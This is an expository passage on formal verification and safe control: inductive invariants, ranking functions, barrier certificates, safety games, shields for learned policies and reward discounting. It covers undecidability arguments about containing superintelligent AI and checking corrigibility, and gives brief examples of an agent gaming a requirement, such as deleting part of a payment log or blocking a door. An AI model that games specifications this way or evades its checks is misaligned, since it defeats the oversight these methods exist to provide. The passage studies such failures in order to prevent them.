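Suppose the goal at the reservoir is a level of 3 or less, and the policy always sends "open". If the gate is already open, the level is a ranking function because it falls by at least 1 each hour. Starting from level 6, the reservoir therefore reaches the goal within three hours. If the gate starts closed, the level may first rise, but we can get a ranking function by adding 2 to the level whenever the gate is closed. For example, at level 5 with the gate closed, the function's value is 7. After a wet hour, the level is 6 and the gate is open, so the value falls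 to 6.

This policy reaches its goal and then empties the reservoir. The ranking function doesn't rule this out, because it only has to decrease until the system reaches the goal. The policy with the nine-state invariant never fails, but in dry weather the reservoir stays at level 4 forever and never reaches level 3.

Floyd allowed a ranking function to take values in any ordered set that contains no endless decreasing sequence. Pairs of whole numbers that are 0 or more qualify if we compare the first numbers and use the second numbers to break ties. Suppose a clerk has three files to close, each with an unknown number of queries, and we track the pair (files left, queries left on the current file). Answering a query lowers the second number. Closing a file lowers the first, so the pair decreases even if the next file has a thousand queries. The clerk must therefore finish eventually, although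 nobody can say in advance how many steps that will take.

### Turning history into part of the state

An invariant is a condition on single states, but many safety properties depend on the past. For example, if an approval must come before any payment, a state that records only the current event is not enough to determine whether a payment is allowed. The solution is to add a memory of past events to the state.

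An *automaton* can provide this memory. It reads the run one step at a time and updates a record, without affecting the system. Here the record has three possible values:

- It starts as "waiting".
- An approval changes "waiting" to "approved".
- A payment changes "waiting" to "violated".
- "Approved" and "violated" never change.

The combined system's state consists of the original state and the record. The requirement is now that the record is never "violated", which is a condition on single states. To require a new approval for each payment, we change one rule so that a payment turns "approved" back into "waiting".

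The same construction works for every safety property. At most, the record contains the whole history, and the condition is that this history is not a bad beginning. A much smaller record is usually enough, because two histories can share a recorded value if exactly the same continuations are acceptable after both. If payments must never outnumber approvals, the record is the number of unused approvals, and "this number is at least 0" is still an ordinary condition on states.

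The new condition usually needs strengthening too. Suppose a payment program sets a flag when an approval arrives and pays only if the flag is set, and one approval is enough for all later payments. The condition "the record is not 'violated'" is not inductive, because it allows a state in which the flag is set but the record is still "waiting", and a payment from that state would be a violation. We therefore add the condition that if the flag is set, the record is "approved". The two conditions together are inductive as long as nothing else can set the flag. If an AI agent can write to the memory where the program stores the flag, the step property fails and so does the proof.

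### Is the distinction only notation?

Keeping a condition true and reaching a goal may seem like the same problem because, as we saw, a condition is "always" true exactly when its opposite is not "eventually" true. In a finite system, we can even turn a question about reaching a goal into one about keeping a condition true.

*Circuit-Based Program Verification* (Chien, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for C programs. To check whether a program always terminates, its tool stores a copy of the program's state at some moment and checks whether the same state can recur before the program ends. If it can, the program can repeat the steps in between forever. If the program has finitely many states and no state can recur, it must terminate. "The program always terminates" thus becomes "the program never returns to the stored state", which is a safety property. In the paper's example, a loop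 starts with a and b both equal to 1 and can return to those values after three rounds, so it may run forever.

On a benchmark of more than 16,000 tasks, the tool that uses this method ranked second of six by number of tasks solved, both for ordinary safety properties and for termination.

The copy also makes the state space much larger. The reservoir has 16 states, but each could now occur with any of 16 stored states or with none, which gives 272 combinations.

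More importantly, the translation requires a finite number of states. A program that keeps adding 1 to a number runs forever without returning to an earlier state. Even a counter with a limit can keep a loop from being detected until the counter overflows and returns to its old value. Chien and colleagues add counters to each program to help reconstruct its inputs, so they leave these counters out when comparing states.

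The translation is also a way to check the system, not to predict the run that someone is observing. With the new reservoir policy, one dry hour at level 4 with the gate closed leads back to the same state. This proves that the level might never reach 3, because the dry weather could last forever, but an observer can't tell from the proof whether the current run will reach 3.

The objection is therefore right about safety properties that depend on history, since whether one of these counts as an invariant depends on what we include in the state. It is also partly right about reaching a goal in a finite system whose rules we know. But for systems with infinitely many states, we still need a ranking function or something similar to prove that a goal will be reached, and what an observer can confirm from a single run differs between the two kinds of requirement.

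### Systems that change continuously

When a system changes smoothly, there is no next step to check. Suppose the reservoir has a hole instead of a gate, and its level h can now be any number. Water leaves through the hole at h/5 units an hour, and the weather adds between 0 and 1 unit an hour. The level starts at 4 or below and must never reach 7.

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, handle such problems with a function B of the state, called a *barrier certificate*. The states where B is 0 form a boundary between the unsafe region and all the runs. In one common version, B must satisfy three conditions:

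- B is 0 or less in every starting state.
- B is greater than 0 in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B equals 0, it is falling, whatever the environment does.

A run could reach the unsafe region only by crossing the boundary while B was rising, which the last condition rules out. For the leaking reservoir, we can use B = h − 6. At level 6, the reservoir loses 1.2 units an hour and gains at most 1, so the level falls and can never rise above 6.

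The condition "B is 0 or less" serves as an inductive invariant here. The method also works for hybrid systems, which combine smooth change with sudden switches, such as a gate opening. In these systems, a switch must never take B from 0 or less to a positive value.

*A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* points out that this method doesn't require working out which states the system can reach. Someone still has to find B. If polynomials describe both the system's motion and the relevant regions, a computer can search for a polynomial B by trying to write certain expressions as sums of squares, which can never be negative. For systems with random disturbances, a related function gives an upper limit on the probability of failure.

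Barrier certificates resemble Lyapunov functions, an older tool for proving that a system settles down. A Lyapunov function is 0 at the desired resting point and positive everywhere else, and it falls over time. If the weather adds exactly 0.8 units an hour, the leaking reservoir settles towards level 4, and the square of the level's distance from 4 is a Lyapunov function.

This resembles a ranking function but proves less about reaching the target. The distance from level 4 halves about every three and a half hours without ever becoming 0, which is possible because positive real numbers, unlike positive whole numbers, can keep decreasing forever.

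A Lyapunov function also proves that something stays true. Because the distance from level 4 never grows, a level that starts within 2 units of 4 stays within 2 units. But this argument fails if the weather varies, since heavy rain can move the level away from 4 even when it starts there. The barrier certificate still works, because it only restricts what happens at level 6.

### What no general procedure can decide

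Removing states always gives an answer for a finite system, but a program with unlimited memory can have infinitely many states. Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. This is the halting problem, and researchers call such problems undecidable.

Checking safety is undecidable. If we add a forbidden action to the end of any program that does nothing forbidden, the new program violates the safety requirement exactly when the original one stops. A procedure that could always tell whether a program will violate the requirement would therefore solve the halting problem.

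If a program violates a safety property, we can still find the violation by running it for long enough. If the program takes inputs, we can try more and more of them for more and more steps. But if there is no violation, the search never ends, and no general procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They suppose that a function can always determine whether running a given program on a given input will harm people. They then construct a program that runs another program and then harms people. Because it causes harm only if the other program stops, the function would also determine whether any given program stops. No function can always do that, so the supposed function cannot exist.

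This result is about all programs taken together. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any program and that its language includes an operation that harms people. They conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it, and that anyone who tries could at best achieve a small but positive error rate.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers have to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. It compared this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. It added that engineers could design a highly capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs.

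Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted.

CSER's reply seems right about what the theorem implies, and the point holds even for a machine that can run every program. Suppose a computer runs whatever code people give it but has no connection to the reservoir's gate. We can prove that the computer never sends a command to the gate, even if we can't predict anything else about the code. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the program can perform the harmful operation. The remaining disagreement, which computability theory does not settle, is about whether a useful superintelligence could lack access to every harmful action, given that it might, for instance,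 persuade people to act for it.

The theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct verdict on every program. A checker can avoid the problem by sometimes returning "not proved". It will then reject some safe programs, and their designers will have to supply a better invariant or simplify the design.

In a related result, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably. This remains true if the algorithm has to cover all finite hardware configurations instead of unlimited inputs. Designers who want proofs can give up completeness and accept that some safe systems will not be certified.

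### Building systems that are easier to check

One response is to restrict the design. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment should come from a system's architecture, because nobody can add a guarantee afterwards to an arbitrary model. It proposes building AI from components and operations that provably have the desired property, and requiring the system to always stop after finitely many steps.

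An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes how this could work. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, one could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. Another method, which takes less computation, is to pass each output to a "judge" program and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one. This guarantees that every output is acceptable if the judge is correct, but Melo and colleagues recognise that ensuring this is the main practical difficulty.

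They also note that the guarantee can fail when someone runs a language model in a loop as an agent. The loop may never end, and the judge assesses only one output at a time, which is not enough to check rules such as requiring approval before payment. Their solution is to force the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps.

Forcing a system to stop makes questions about it decidable, but a proof doesn't require it. The reservoir policy runs forever, and 18 steps were enough to prove it safe. Stopping also doesn't suit every task, because a town needs someone or something to operate the gate every day. If the town restarts a controller each morning, the sequence of sessions is again endless. Each session must then leave the reservoir in a state from which the next can start safely, so the condition at the start of each session is an inductive invariant whose steps are whole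 sessions.

Another response is to check only a limited number of steps. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how to verify that an AI is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi proves that whether a violation will ever occur is undecidable for arbitrary agents and environments, and that it remains undecidable even with access to the results of an oversight method, such as a debate between AI systems, if the agents can use those results too.

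Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict themselves to designs that are easy to verify, and instead proposes requiring that the probability of a violation within a finite horizon of H steps be exactly 0. Nayebi argues that a randomised test can check this efficiently. The test runs the agent repeatedly, adds noise to protect privacy, and reports "safe" if the estimated frequency of violations is below 1/4. But an agent that commits a violation in one run out of ten would usually pass, so the test can detect frequent violations but does not establish that the probability is 0.

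An exact check over a finite horizon of H steps is possible if each step has only finitely many outcomes, though the number of possible runs can grow very quickly. Such a check does not rule out a violation at step H + 1. An inductive proof covers only one step, but it does so from every state that satisfies the invariant, not just from the beginning of a run, so its conclusion has no time limit.

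### Language models that find invariants

Finding an inductive invariant is often the hardest part of a proof, and no algorithm can do it for every program. Checking a proposed invariant is usually much easier. This makes the task suitable for language models, because a model can generate candidates and a separate program can check them.

In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) trained small language models to do this for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny checks that an invariant is true when a loop begins, that each round preserves it, and that it is strong enough for the rest of the proof.

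To create training examples, King and Koutavas took correct invariants and damaged them in 26 ways, such as deleting a clause or changing a limit. For example, if a loop counts i from 0 to n, "i ≤ n" is an inductive invariant, but "i < n" fails when i reaches n. They kept the versions that Dafny rejected and paired each with the error message and the correct invariant, so the models could learn to repair wrong guesses as well as make new ones.

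Training raised the share of 472 test programs that Google's Gemma-4-E4B could verify from 8.1% to 50.8%, and the share for Qwen3.5-4B from 9.3% to 53.6%. Both models are small enough to run on ordinary consumer hardware. Letting the untrained Gemma model reason before answering raised its share to only 26.7%.

Nobody has to trust the language model for these proofs to be reliable. A bad guess wastes time, but Dafny will reject it unless Dafny itself has a bug. People still have to decide what the program should do, because the models receive the requirements and supply only the invariants. King and Koutavas also take the ranking functions as given, so the tests don't measure whether the models can prove that a loop ends.

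## How is a policy found that keeps a condition true?

In the previous section, the reservoir already had a policy and the proof came afterwards. To find a policy, researchers treat the problem as a game between the policy and the environment. In each round the policy picks an action, the environment responds in any way the model permits, and the two together determine the next state. The policy wins a *safety game* if the run stays within a given set of acceptable states forever. It wins a *reachability game* if the run enters a target state at some time. The game treats the weather as an opponent because a policy that succeeds against the worst possible weather will succeed in any other.

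### Keeping a condition true by deleting states

The algorithm for a safety game starts with too many states and removes those that cannot stay.

1. Let W be the set of all acceptable states.
2. Delete a state from W if every action available there could lead outside W. A state stays only if some action leads back into W whatever the environment does.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

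Twelve of the reservoir's states have an acceptable level. The first pass deletes level 6 with the gate closed and levels 1 and 2 with the gate open, because any command given in those states would take effect too late. The second pass deletes nothing, leaving the nine states from the previous section.

This time we didn't assume a policy, so the calculation also shows which commands keep the reservoir inside the set.

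| State | Level an hour later | Safe commands |
|---|---|---|
| level 1, closed | 1 or 2 | close |
| level 2, closed | 2 or 3 | close |
| level 3, closed | 3 or 4 | open or close |
| level 4, closed | 4 or 5 | open or close |
| level 5, closed | 5 or 6 | open |
| level 3, open | 1 or 2 | close |
| level 4, open | 2 or 3 | close |
| level 5, open | 3 or 4 | open or close |
| level 6, open | 4 or 5 | open or close |

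For example, keeping the gate open at level 4 is unsafe because a dry hour would lead to level 2 with the gate open, a state the first pass deleted.

The final W is a *controlled invariant set*, a set of states in which some policy can keep the system forever, whatever the environment does. If we pick one safe command for each state in W, then W is an inductive invariant for the resulting policy.

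W is also the largest controlled invariant set within the acceptable states. The environment can cause a failure in one step from any state that the first pass deletes, within two steps from any state that the second pass deletes, and so on. No policy can therefore guarantee the condition from a deleted state. Mathematicians call W a *greatest fixed point* because step 2 leaves it unchanged and it contains every other set of acceptable states that step 2 leaves unchanged.

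### Reaching a target by adding states

The algorithm for a reachability game starts with too few states and adds more. Di Stasio and Vardi (2026) use it as a building block for harder games.

1. Let W be the set of target states.
2. Add a state to W if some action available there leads into W whatever the environment does.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass adds nothing.

Their version can also keep unsafe states out of W. Suppose the goal is to bring the reservoir to level 3 or lower without emptying or overflowing it. The target states are levels 1, 2 and 3 with either gate position. The first pass adds level 4 with the gate open, and the second adds level 5 with the gate open. The third adds level 6 with the gate open and level 4 with it closed. The fourth adds level 5 with the gate closed, and the fifth adds nothing.

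W now has 11 states. The number of the pass that added a state gives the hours the policy may need to reach a target from there, so the pass number is a ranking function. W is a *least fixed point*, the smallest set that contains the targets and to which step 2 adds nothing. It includes levels 1 and 2 with the gate open, even though the reservoir may be empty an hour later, because the policy only has to reach the goal once.

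The starting points matter because circular reasoning is valid for keeping a condition true but not for reaching a target. In a controlled invariant set, states can depend on each other for their safety. Level 1 with the gate closed is safe partly because, in dry weather, closing leads back to level 1 with the gate closed. Repeating this loop brings the system no closer to a target, so the reachability algorithm excludes such loops by adding a state to W only if it leads to states already in W.

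### Why only safety games have a most permissive policy

In four of the nine states, both gate commands are safe, so we can replace the table with a single rule, which is to use any safe command. This rule covers 16 policies that choose by the current state alone. It also covers every successful policy that uses past weather or tosses a coin, because any other command would lead to a deleted state in some weather. The rule is therefore the *most permissive* policy. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) gives the general version, which is that in any safety game it is enough to forbid the steps that leave W.

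In a reachability game, by contrast, a rule that allows every move that keeps the goal within reach doesn't guarantee reaching it. Suppose the level is 4 with the gate closed, and the goal is again 3 or less. Sending "open" makes progress. Sending "close" also keeps the goal within reach, because the next state will be level 4 or 5 with the gate closed, and both are among the 11 states. An operator can wait for one dry hour, or a hundred, before opening the gate and still succeed. But a rule that permits every such delay also permits waiting forever, and in dry weather the level would then stay at 4.

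Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz prove in *Permissive strategies* (2002) that a game has a most permissive winning policy only if it is essentially a safety game. Suppose an endless run loses, even though the policy could still have won from every state along the way. For each finite beginning of that run, some winning policy follows it to the end and then wins. A most permissive winning policy would have to permit all these beginnings and therefore the whole run, but a winning policy cannot permit a losing run.

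Adding a deadline avoids this problem. Bernet and colleagues settle for a policy that permits everything that any winning policy without memory permits, and show that one always exists. In a reachability game, a winning policy without memory never visits the same state twice before reaching the target, since the environment could otherwise repeat the loop forever. It therefore needs no more steps than there are states. If we add a countdown of that length to the state, the goal becomes "reach the target before the countdown runs out", which is a safety property. The operator may then delay, but not indefinitely. For more complicated goals, the method needs several counters, and the resulting safety game can be exponentially larger than the original.

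Another approach is to look for a winning policy that blocks as little as possible. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) measures how much a policy blocks by the average number or weight of the steps it forbids.

Bernet and colleagues point out that a permissive controller, which allows several actions, can carry on if one of them is temporarily unavailable, and that engineers can refine it later without starting again. It also lets a separate decision-maker, such as a learning algorithm, choose among the permitted actions.

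### Shielding a learned policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the errors may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called a *shield* that sits between the learning system and its environment. Engineers supply a safety property and a rough model of the environment. A computer combines them into a safety game and calculates W. The shield tracks the game's current state and lets an action through only if it is certain to keep the game in W. It can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or wait for the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe.

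A shield may need to change little about a policy. The threshold policy sends "open" at level 4 or more and "close" otherwise, and its command is already safe in eight of the nine states. In the ninth, level 4 with the gate open, the shield replaces "open" with "close". With this one change, the policy never fails from any of the nine states.

Alshiekh and colleagues work through a similar example, a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the valve from opening above level 93. This limit follows from the rules, because three seconds at 2 litres a second could raise the level by 6 litres, to 99. Similarly, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, since the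 tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again.

They also prove that a shield blocks an action only when necessary. In at least one environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, the blocked action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did afterwards.

In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block without hitting the walls. It moved 3 pixels at a time in a 480-by-480-pixel area and earned a reward for each step in the right direction. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The car without a shield improved but was still crashing at the end of the simulation, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In an Atari submarine game, a shield that made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out prevented violations without changing the learner's score.

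The safety comes from the shield, not from what the system has learned. One option in training is to give the learner's unsafe choice the reward for the safe action that replaced it. The learner may then keep choosing unsafe actions, because it isn't penalized for them. Another option is to punish unsafe choices, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still make some. With either option, the shield has to stay in place after training.

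### Shields that tolerate some failures

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to failure, however unlikely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that only have to keep the probability of failure below a limit. It proves that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some systems have no shield that both keeps to the limit and leaves every acceptable policy unchanged.

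Their proof uses a small example. Suppose chance sends a robot to room A or room B with equal probability, and each room has one action that causes failure and one that doesn't. The probability of failure may be at most 50%. A policy that picks the harmful action in only one of the rooms is acceptable, since it fails half the time, but a policy that picks it in both always fails. When the robot is in room A, the shield can't observe what the policy would have done in room B. If the shield permits the harmful action in both rooms, a policy that always picks it will exceed the limit, and if the shield blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an acceptable policy.

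Heck and colleagues therefore look for shields that stay within the limit but would exceed it if they permitted any additional policy. Usually many shields meet this condition. In the example, one permits the harmful action only in room A and another only in room B, so someone has to choose between them.

A shield that allows a limited probability of failure can be built step by step from records of what an agent tried to do. In the larger of two simulated drone-delivery tasks, an agent that ignored safety failed with probability 91.2%. A classical shield reduced this to 0 but let through only 16% of the agent's choices. With the limit set at 20%, a shield built from the records let through 74.3% of them. The agent then failed with probability 20%, exactly the limit, as one would expect when a shield restricts it no more than necessary.

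### Control barrier functions

In continuous systems, levels, speeds and distances can take any value, so nobody can list the states and delete them one by one. Engineers instead use *control barrier functions*. The barrier certificates of the previous section prove that a given system is safe, and control barrier functions extend them to systems whose controller can still choose between actions.

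Suppose a reservoir has a valve that acts instantly and can release any amount u between 0 and 2 units an hour. The weather adds an amount w between 0 and 1, so the level x changes at rate w − u. The level must stay between 1 and 6.

A control barrier function h is 0 or more in the states the system may occupy and negative outside them. In every state it may occupy, some available action must guarantee that

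dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

for a fixed positive number α. This means that h may fall, but only in proportion to its current value. The closer the system gets to the boundary, the more slowly it must approach. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after a time t, so it never becomes negative.

For the upper limit we can use h = 6 − x. Its rate of change is u − w, which is lowest when w = 1. With α = 1, the condition becomes u − 1 ≥ −(6 − x), or u ≥ x − 5. For the lower limit we can use h = x − 1, and the worst case is w = 0. The condition is then u ≤ x − 1. Together they give a simple rule:

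x − 5 ≤ u ≤ x − 1

Between levels 3 and 5, the valve may be at any setting. At level 5.5 it must release at least 0.5 units an hour, and at level 6 at least 1, the most the weather can add. At level 1 it must be shut.

A *safety filter* applies this rule to any other controller, including a learned one. It passes on the controller's output if the rule permits it and otherwise substitutes the nearest permitted value. If the controller would release nothing at level 5.5, the filter releases 0.5. In systems with several controls, finding the nearest permitted combination is usually a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve many times a second. Heck and colleagues describe shielding as the counterpart of this filtering.

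*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. In cruise control, the driver sets a speed, but the car must also keep its distance from the car in front. The controller treats the speed as an objective and the distance as a constraint, so the car departs from the set speed when the two conflict.

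Unlike a classical shield, a control barrier function usually restricts the controller earlier than necessary. For example, at level 5.5 the reservoir's valve could stay shut until the level reached 6. A larger α brings the rule closer to that limit but leaves less room for errors in the model.

Finding h is the harder task. If a command to the valve took an hour to take effect, 6 − x would no longer be a control barrier function, because at level 6 with the valve shut, nothing could stop the level from rising. We would need a function of both the level and the valve's position. In a finite system, the deletion algorithm accounts for the delay automatically, but in a continuous one, the deletions may never end.

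### What the calculations cost

According to Di Stasio and Vardi, a reachability game can be solved in time proportional to its size, and *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* gives the same result for safety games. For a safety game, the program counts the safe actions in each state. When it deletes a state, it checks only the steps that lead there and lowers the counts of the states they come from. It then deletes any state whose count has fallen to 0. The program therefore processes each step only once, which keeps the total time proportional to the size of the game.

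The game itself can be enormous, though. A system with 40 switches has 2⁴⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion.

*Reactive synthesis* is the automatic construction of a policy from a requirement in temporal logic. A program first translates the formula into an automaton that records whatever matters about the past. It then combines the automaton with a model of the environment and solves the resulting game. For an LTL formula of length n, this can take *doubly exponential* time, growing roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and no algorithm can avoid such growth in the worst case.

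The number of states in the automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Suppose visitors register codes of n bits at a door's keypad, and later somebody enters one code. The door must open exactly if a visitor registered that code earlier. A formula for this rule needs to mention each bit only a few times, so its length is proportional to n. But there are 2ⁿ possible codes, and the automaton has to record which of them visitors have registered. It needs a state for each possible set of registered codes, which makes 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, or about 4.3 billion for 5-bit codes.

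LTL also includes requirements that no safety game can express, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". As *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) explains, every LTL requirement can be turned into a *parity game*. In a parity game, each state has a whole number called its priority, and the policy wins if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For example, we can give states priority 1 while a request is waiting and priority 0 otherwise. The policy then wins if every request gets an answer, because priority 0 keeps coming back, and loses if some request waits forever, because only priority 1 occurs from then on.

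Researchers had long known that a short certificate can confirm the winner of a parity game, whichever player wins, but they had no fast algorithm for finding the winner. In 2017, Calude, Jain and three colleagues found a quasipolynomial-time algorithm. *Favorite Theorems* (2024), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, calls the result surprising. Quasipolynomial growth lies between polynomial and exponential growth. If n is 1,000, then n³ is a billion, n to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

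A polynomial algorithm followed in November 2026, through a different kind of game. In a *mean-payoff game*, each step has a positive or negative payment. One player tries to make the long-run average payment high, and the other tries to make it low. In October, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) still described a polynomial algorithm for these games as "a major open question". *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives one. It allows some positions where chance picks the next step, and the algorithm is polynomial for any fixed number of these positions, including none.

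The case with no random positions also covers parity games, by a known reduction. Soleymani and Farina (2026) credit it to Jurdziński (1998) in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. Suppose a game has n states and priorities from 0 to d. A state with priority p gets the payment nᵈ⁻ᵖ if p is even and −nᵈ⁻ᵖ if p is odd. Both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state, so play eventually repeats a cycle of at most n states. In that cycle, one payment for the smallest priority outweighs all the payments for larger priorities combined, so the average payment is positive exactly when the smallest priority in the cycle is even.

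These payments can be huge, and older algorithms for mean-payoff games were not enough because their running time grew with the size of the payments. The number of operations in Lu and colleagues' algorithm does not depend on the payments. The algorithm keeps a policy for each player and calculates what each policy guarantees against the opponent's best reply. The true value lies between the two guarantees, and each round at least halves the largest gap between them.

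This result settles a theoretical question but probably won't speed up synthesis soon. The bound for one part of the algorithm includes the sixtieth power of the number of variables. Solving the game is also only one step in synthesis, and another step, translating an LTL formula, can still produce a doubly exponential number of states.

### Requirements that no policy can meet

Researchers call a requirement *realizable* if some policy meets it whatever the environment does. If the deletion algorithm removes every starting state, the requirement is not realizable.

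Suppose the town wants a steadier reservoir, with a level that always stays between 3 and 5. There are now six acceptable states.

- The first pass deletes level 5 with the gate closed and levels 3 and 4 with the gate open.
- The second pass deletes level 4 with the gate closed. From there, closing could lead to level 5 with the gate closed, and opening could lead to level 4 with the gate open.
- The third pass deletes the remaining two states, because after a wet hour both lead to level 4.

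No state is left, so under any policy and from any start, some weather breaks the requirement within three hours. If the town accepts levels from 2 to 5, five states remain, so four neighbouring levels are the narrowest range that any policy can maintain with this gate. The town has to accept the wider range, buy a faster gate or find out whether the weather is less variable than the model assumes.

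A requirement can be unrealizable even if, for every sequence of weather, some sequence of commands satisfies it. For example, an operator could meet the requirement "Send 'open' exactly when it will rain in the next hour" only by knowing the weather in advance. Showing that a requirement is free of contradictions therefore does not show that a policy could meet it.

### Meeting a requirement by breaking its assumptions

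Engineers often write a requirement in the form "if the environment behaves as we assume, the condition holds". In logic, such a statement is also true when the assumption is false, so a policy can satisfy the requirement by making the assumption false.

For example, suppose a delivery robot must visit an office again and again, provided that people open the office door again and again:

(G F door open) → (G F robot in office)

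A robot can satisfy this formula without ever entering the office by parking against the door so that nobody can open it. A synthesis program that checks only the formula may return this policy. An AI agent could likewise satisfy "if the payment log is complete, every payment in it has an approval" by deleting part of the log.

One way to prevent this is to build the assumption into the rules of the game. In the reservoir example, the weather adds 0 or 1 unit after any command, so no policy can interfere with it. Another way is to add a requirement that the policy never remove the environment's ability to satisfy the assumption. The robot would then have to leave people able to open the door. Both methods work only if the engineers have thought of the ways the system could affect its surroundings.

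The environment can also break an assumption on its own. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, this counts as a win for the system, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. A single observation that contradicts the model takes the game to what they call a "paradise state", from which the system can no longer lose, and the shield then allows every action.

Suppose the reservoir is at level 2 with the gate closed, the operator sends "close", and a cloudburst adds 3 units in an hour, though the model allows at most 1. The reservoir is now at level 5 with the gate closed, which is one of the nine states, and the safe command is "open". A shield built by this recipe would also accept "close", and two ordinary wet hours would then make the reservoir overflow. A designer can avoid this by restarting the shield from the measured state whenever that state is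 still in W, and sounding an alarm otherwise.

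## Can a reward function express "always"?

A shield needs a model of what the environment can do. When nobody has such a model, engineers often use reinforcement learning alone. After each action, the system observes the next state and receives a number, the *reward*, and gradually adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Designers who want a condition to stay true must then express it through the reward.

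The usual model of the environment is a *Markov decision process*, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The weather at the reservoir is now random instead of being chosen by an opponent. Each policy has some probability of keeping the level between 1 and 6 forever, and the best policy maximizes this probability. The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities and can learn about them only by acting.

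Some tasks are *episodic*. A game of chess ends and the next one starts from the same position, so the learner gets a fresh start after every mistake. Other tasks, such as running a reservoir, are *continuing* and have no planned end. Their rewards can add up to infinity, so most algorithms use a *discount factor* γ, slightly below 1, and maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

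where rₜ is the reward at step t.

### How discounting hides a distant violation

With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps ahead is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If a violation gives a reward of −1, an agent that maximises discounted reward will accept a violation 1,000 steps from now for an immediate reward of 0.001, because that reward is over 20 times the size of the discounted penalty.

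A larger penalty only postpones the problem. With a penalty of 1, the gain of 0.001 outweighs any violation at least 688 steps ahead, and with a penalty of 1,000, it outweighs any violation at least 1,375 steps ahead. Raising γ to 0.9999 has a similar effect. A penalty 1,000 steps ahead is then multiplied by 0.90, but one 100,000 steps ahead is multiplied by only 0.00005. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, add that learning becomes slow and can become unstable as γ approaches 1.

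Discounting does no harm if the reward contains only the penalty and some policy never violates the condition. That policy scores 0, and every policy that might violate the condition scores less. Discounting becomes a problem when the reward also depends on something else, as it does in most practical tasks, or when every policy carries some risk of violation.

### No discounted reward works in every environment

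Suppose the reservoir's gate is worn, and each hour it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of jamming and causing an overflow. The operator can have the gate repaired, but only now. The repair has a 10% chance of breaking the gate at once, and otherwise the gate will never fail. The reservoir therefore stays safe forever with probability 90% if the gate is repaired and probability 0 if it isn't, because the worn gate is certain to jam eventually.

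With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for the overflow, the expected discounted penalty is 0.1 for the repair and about 0.0099 for leaving the gate alone, so the learner will leave it alone. Raising the penalty for the overflow doesn't help, because it multiplies both values by the same factor. A discount factor above about 0.9991 gives the right choice here, but if the hourly chance of overflow were one in a million, γ would have to be above 0.99999. The designer would need to know the chance of overflow before choosing γ.

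Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem has no general solution. If designers know the states and actions but not the probabilities, no discounted reward guarantees that the policies with the highest value are also the most likely to meet the requirement. This holds even for rewards that depend on the whole history. They give the proof for reaching a target and note that it is easy to adapt to safety.

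For the gate, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose someone proposes a reward and a discount factor. Take an environment in which the repair always breaks the gate and the worn gate never fails. Leaving the gate alone must then have a higher value than repairing it, by some margin.
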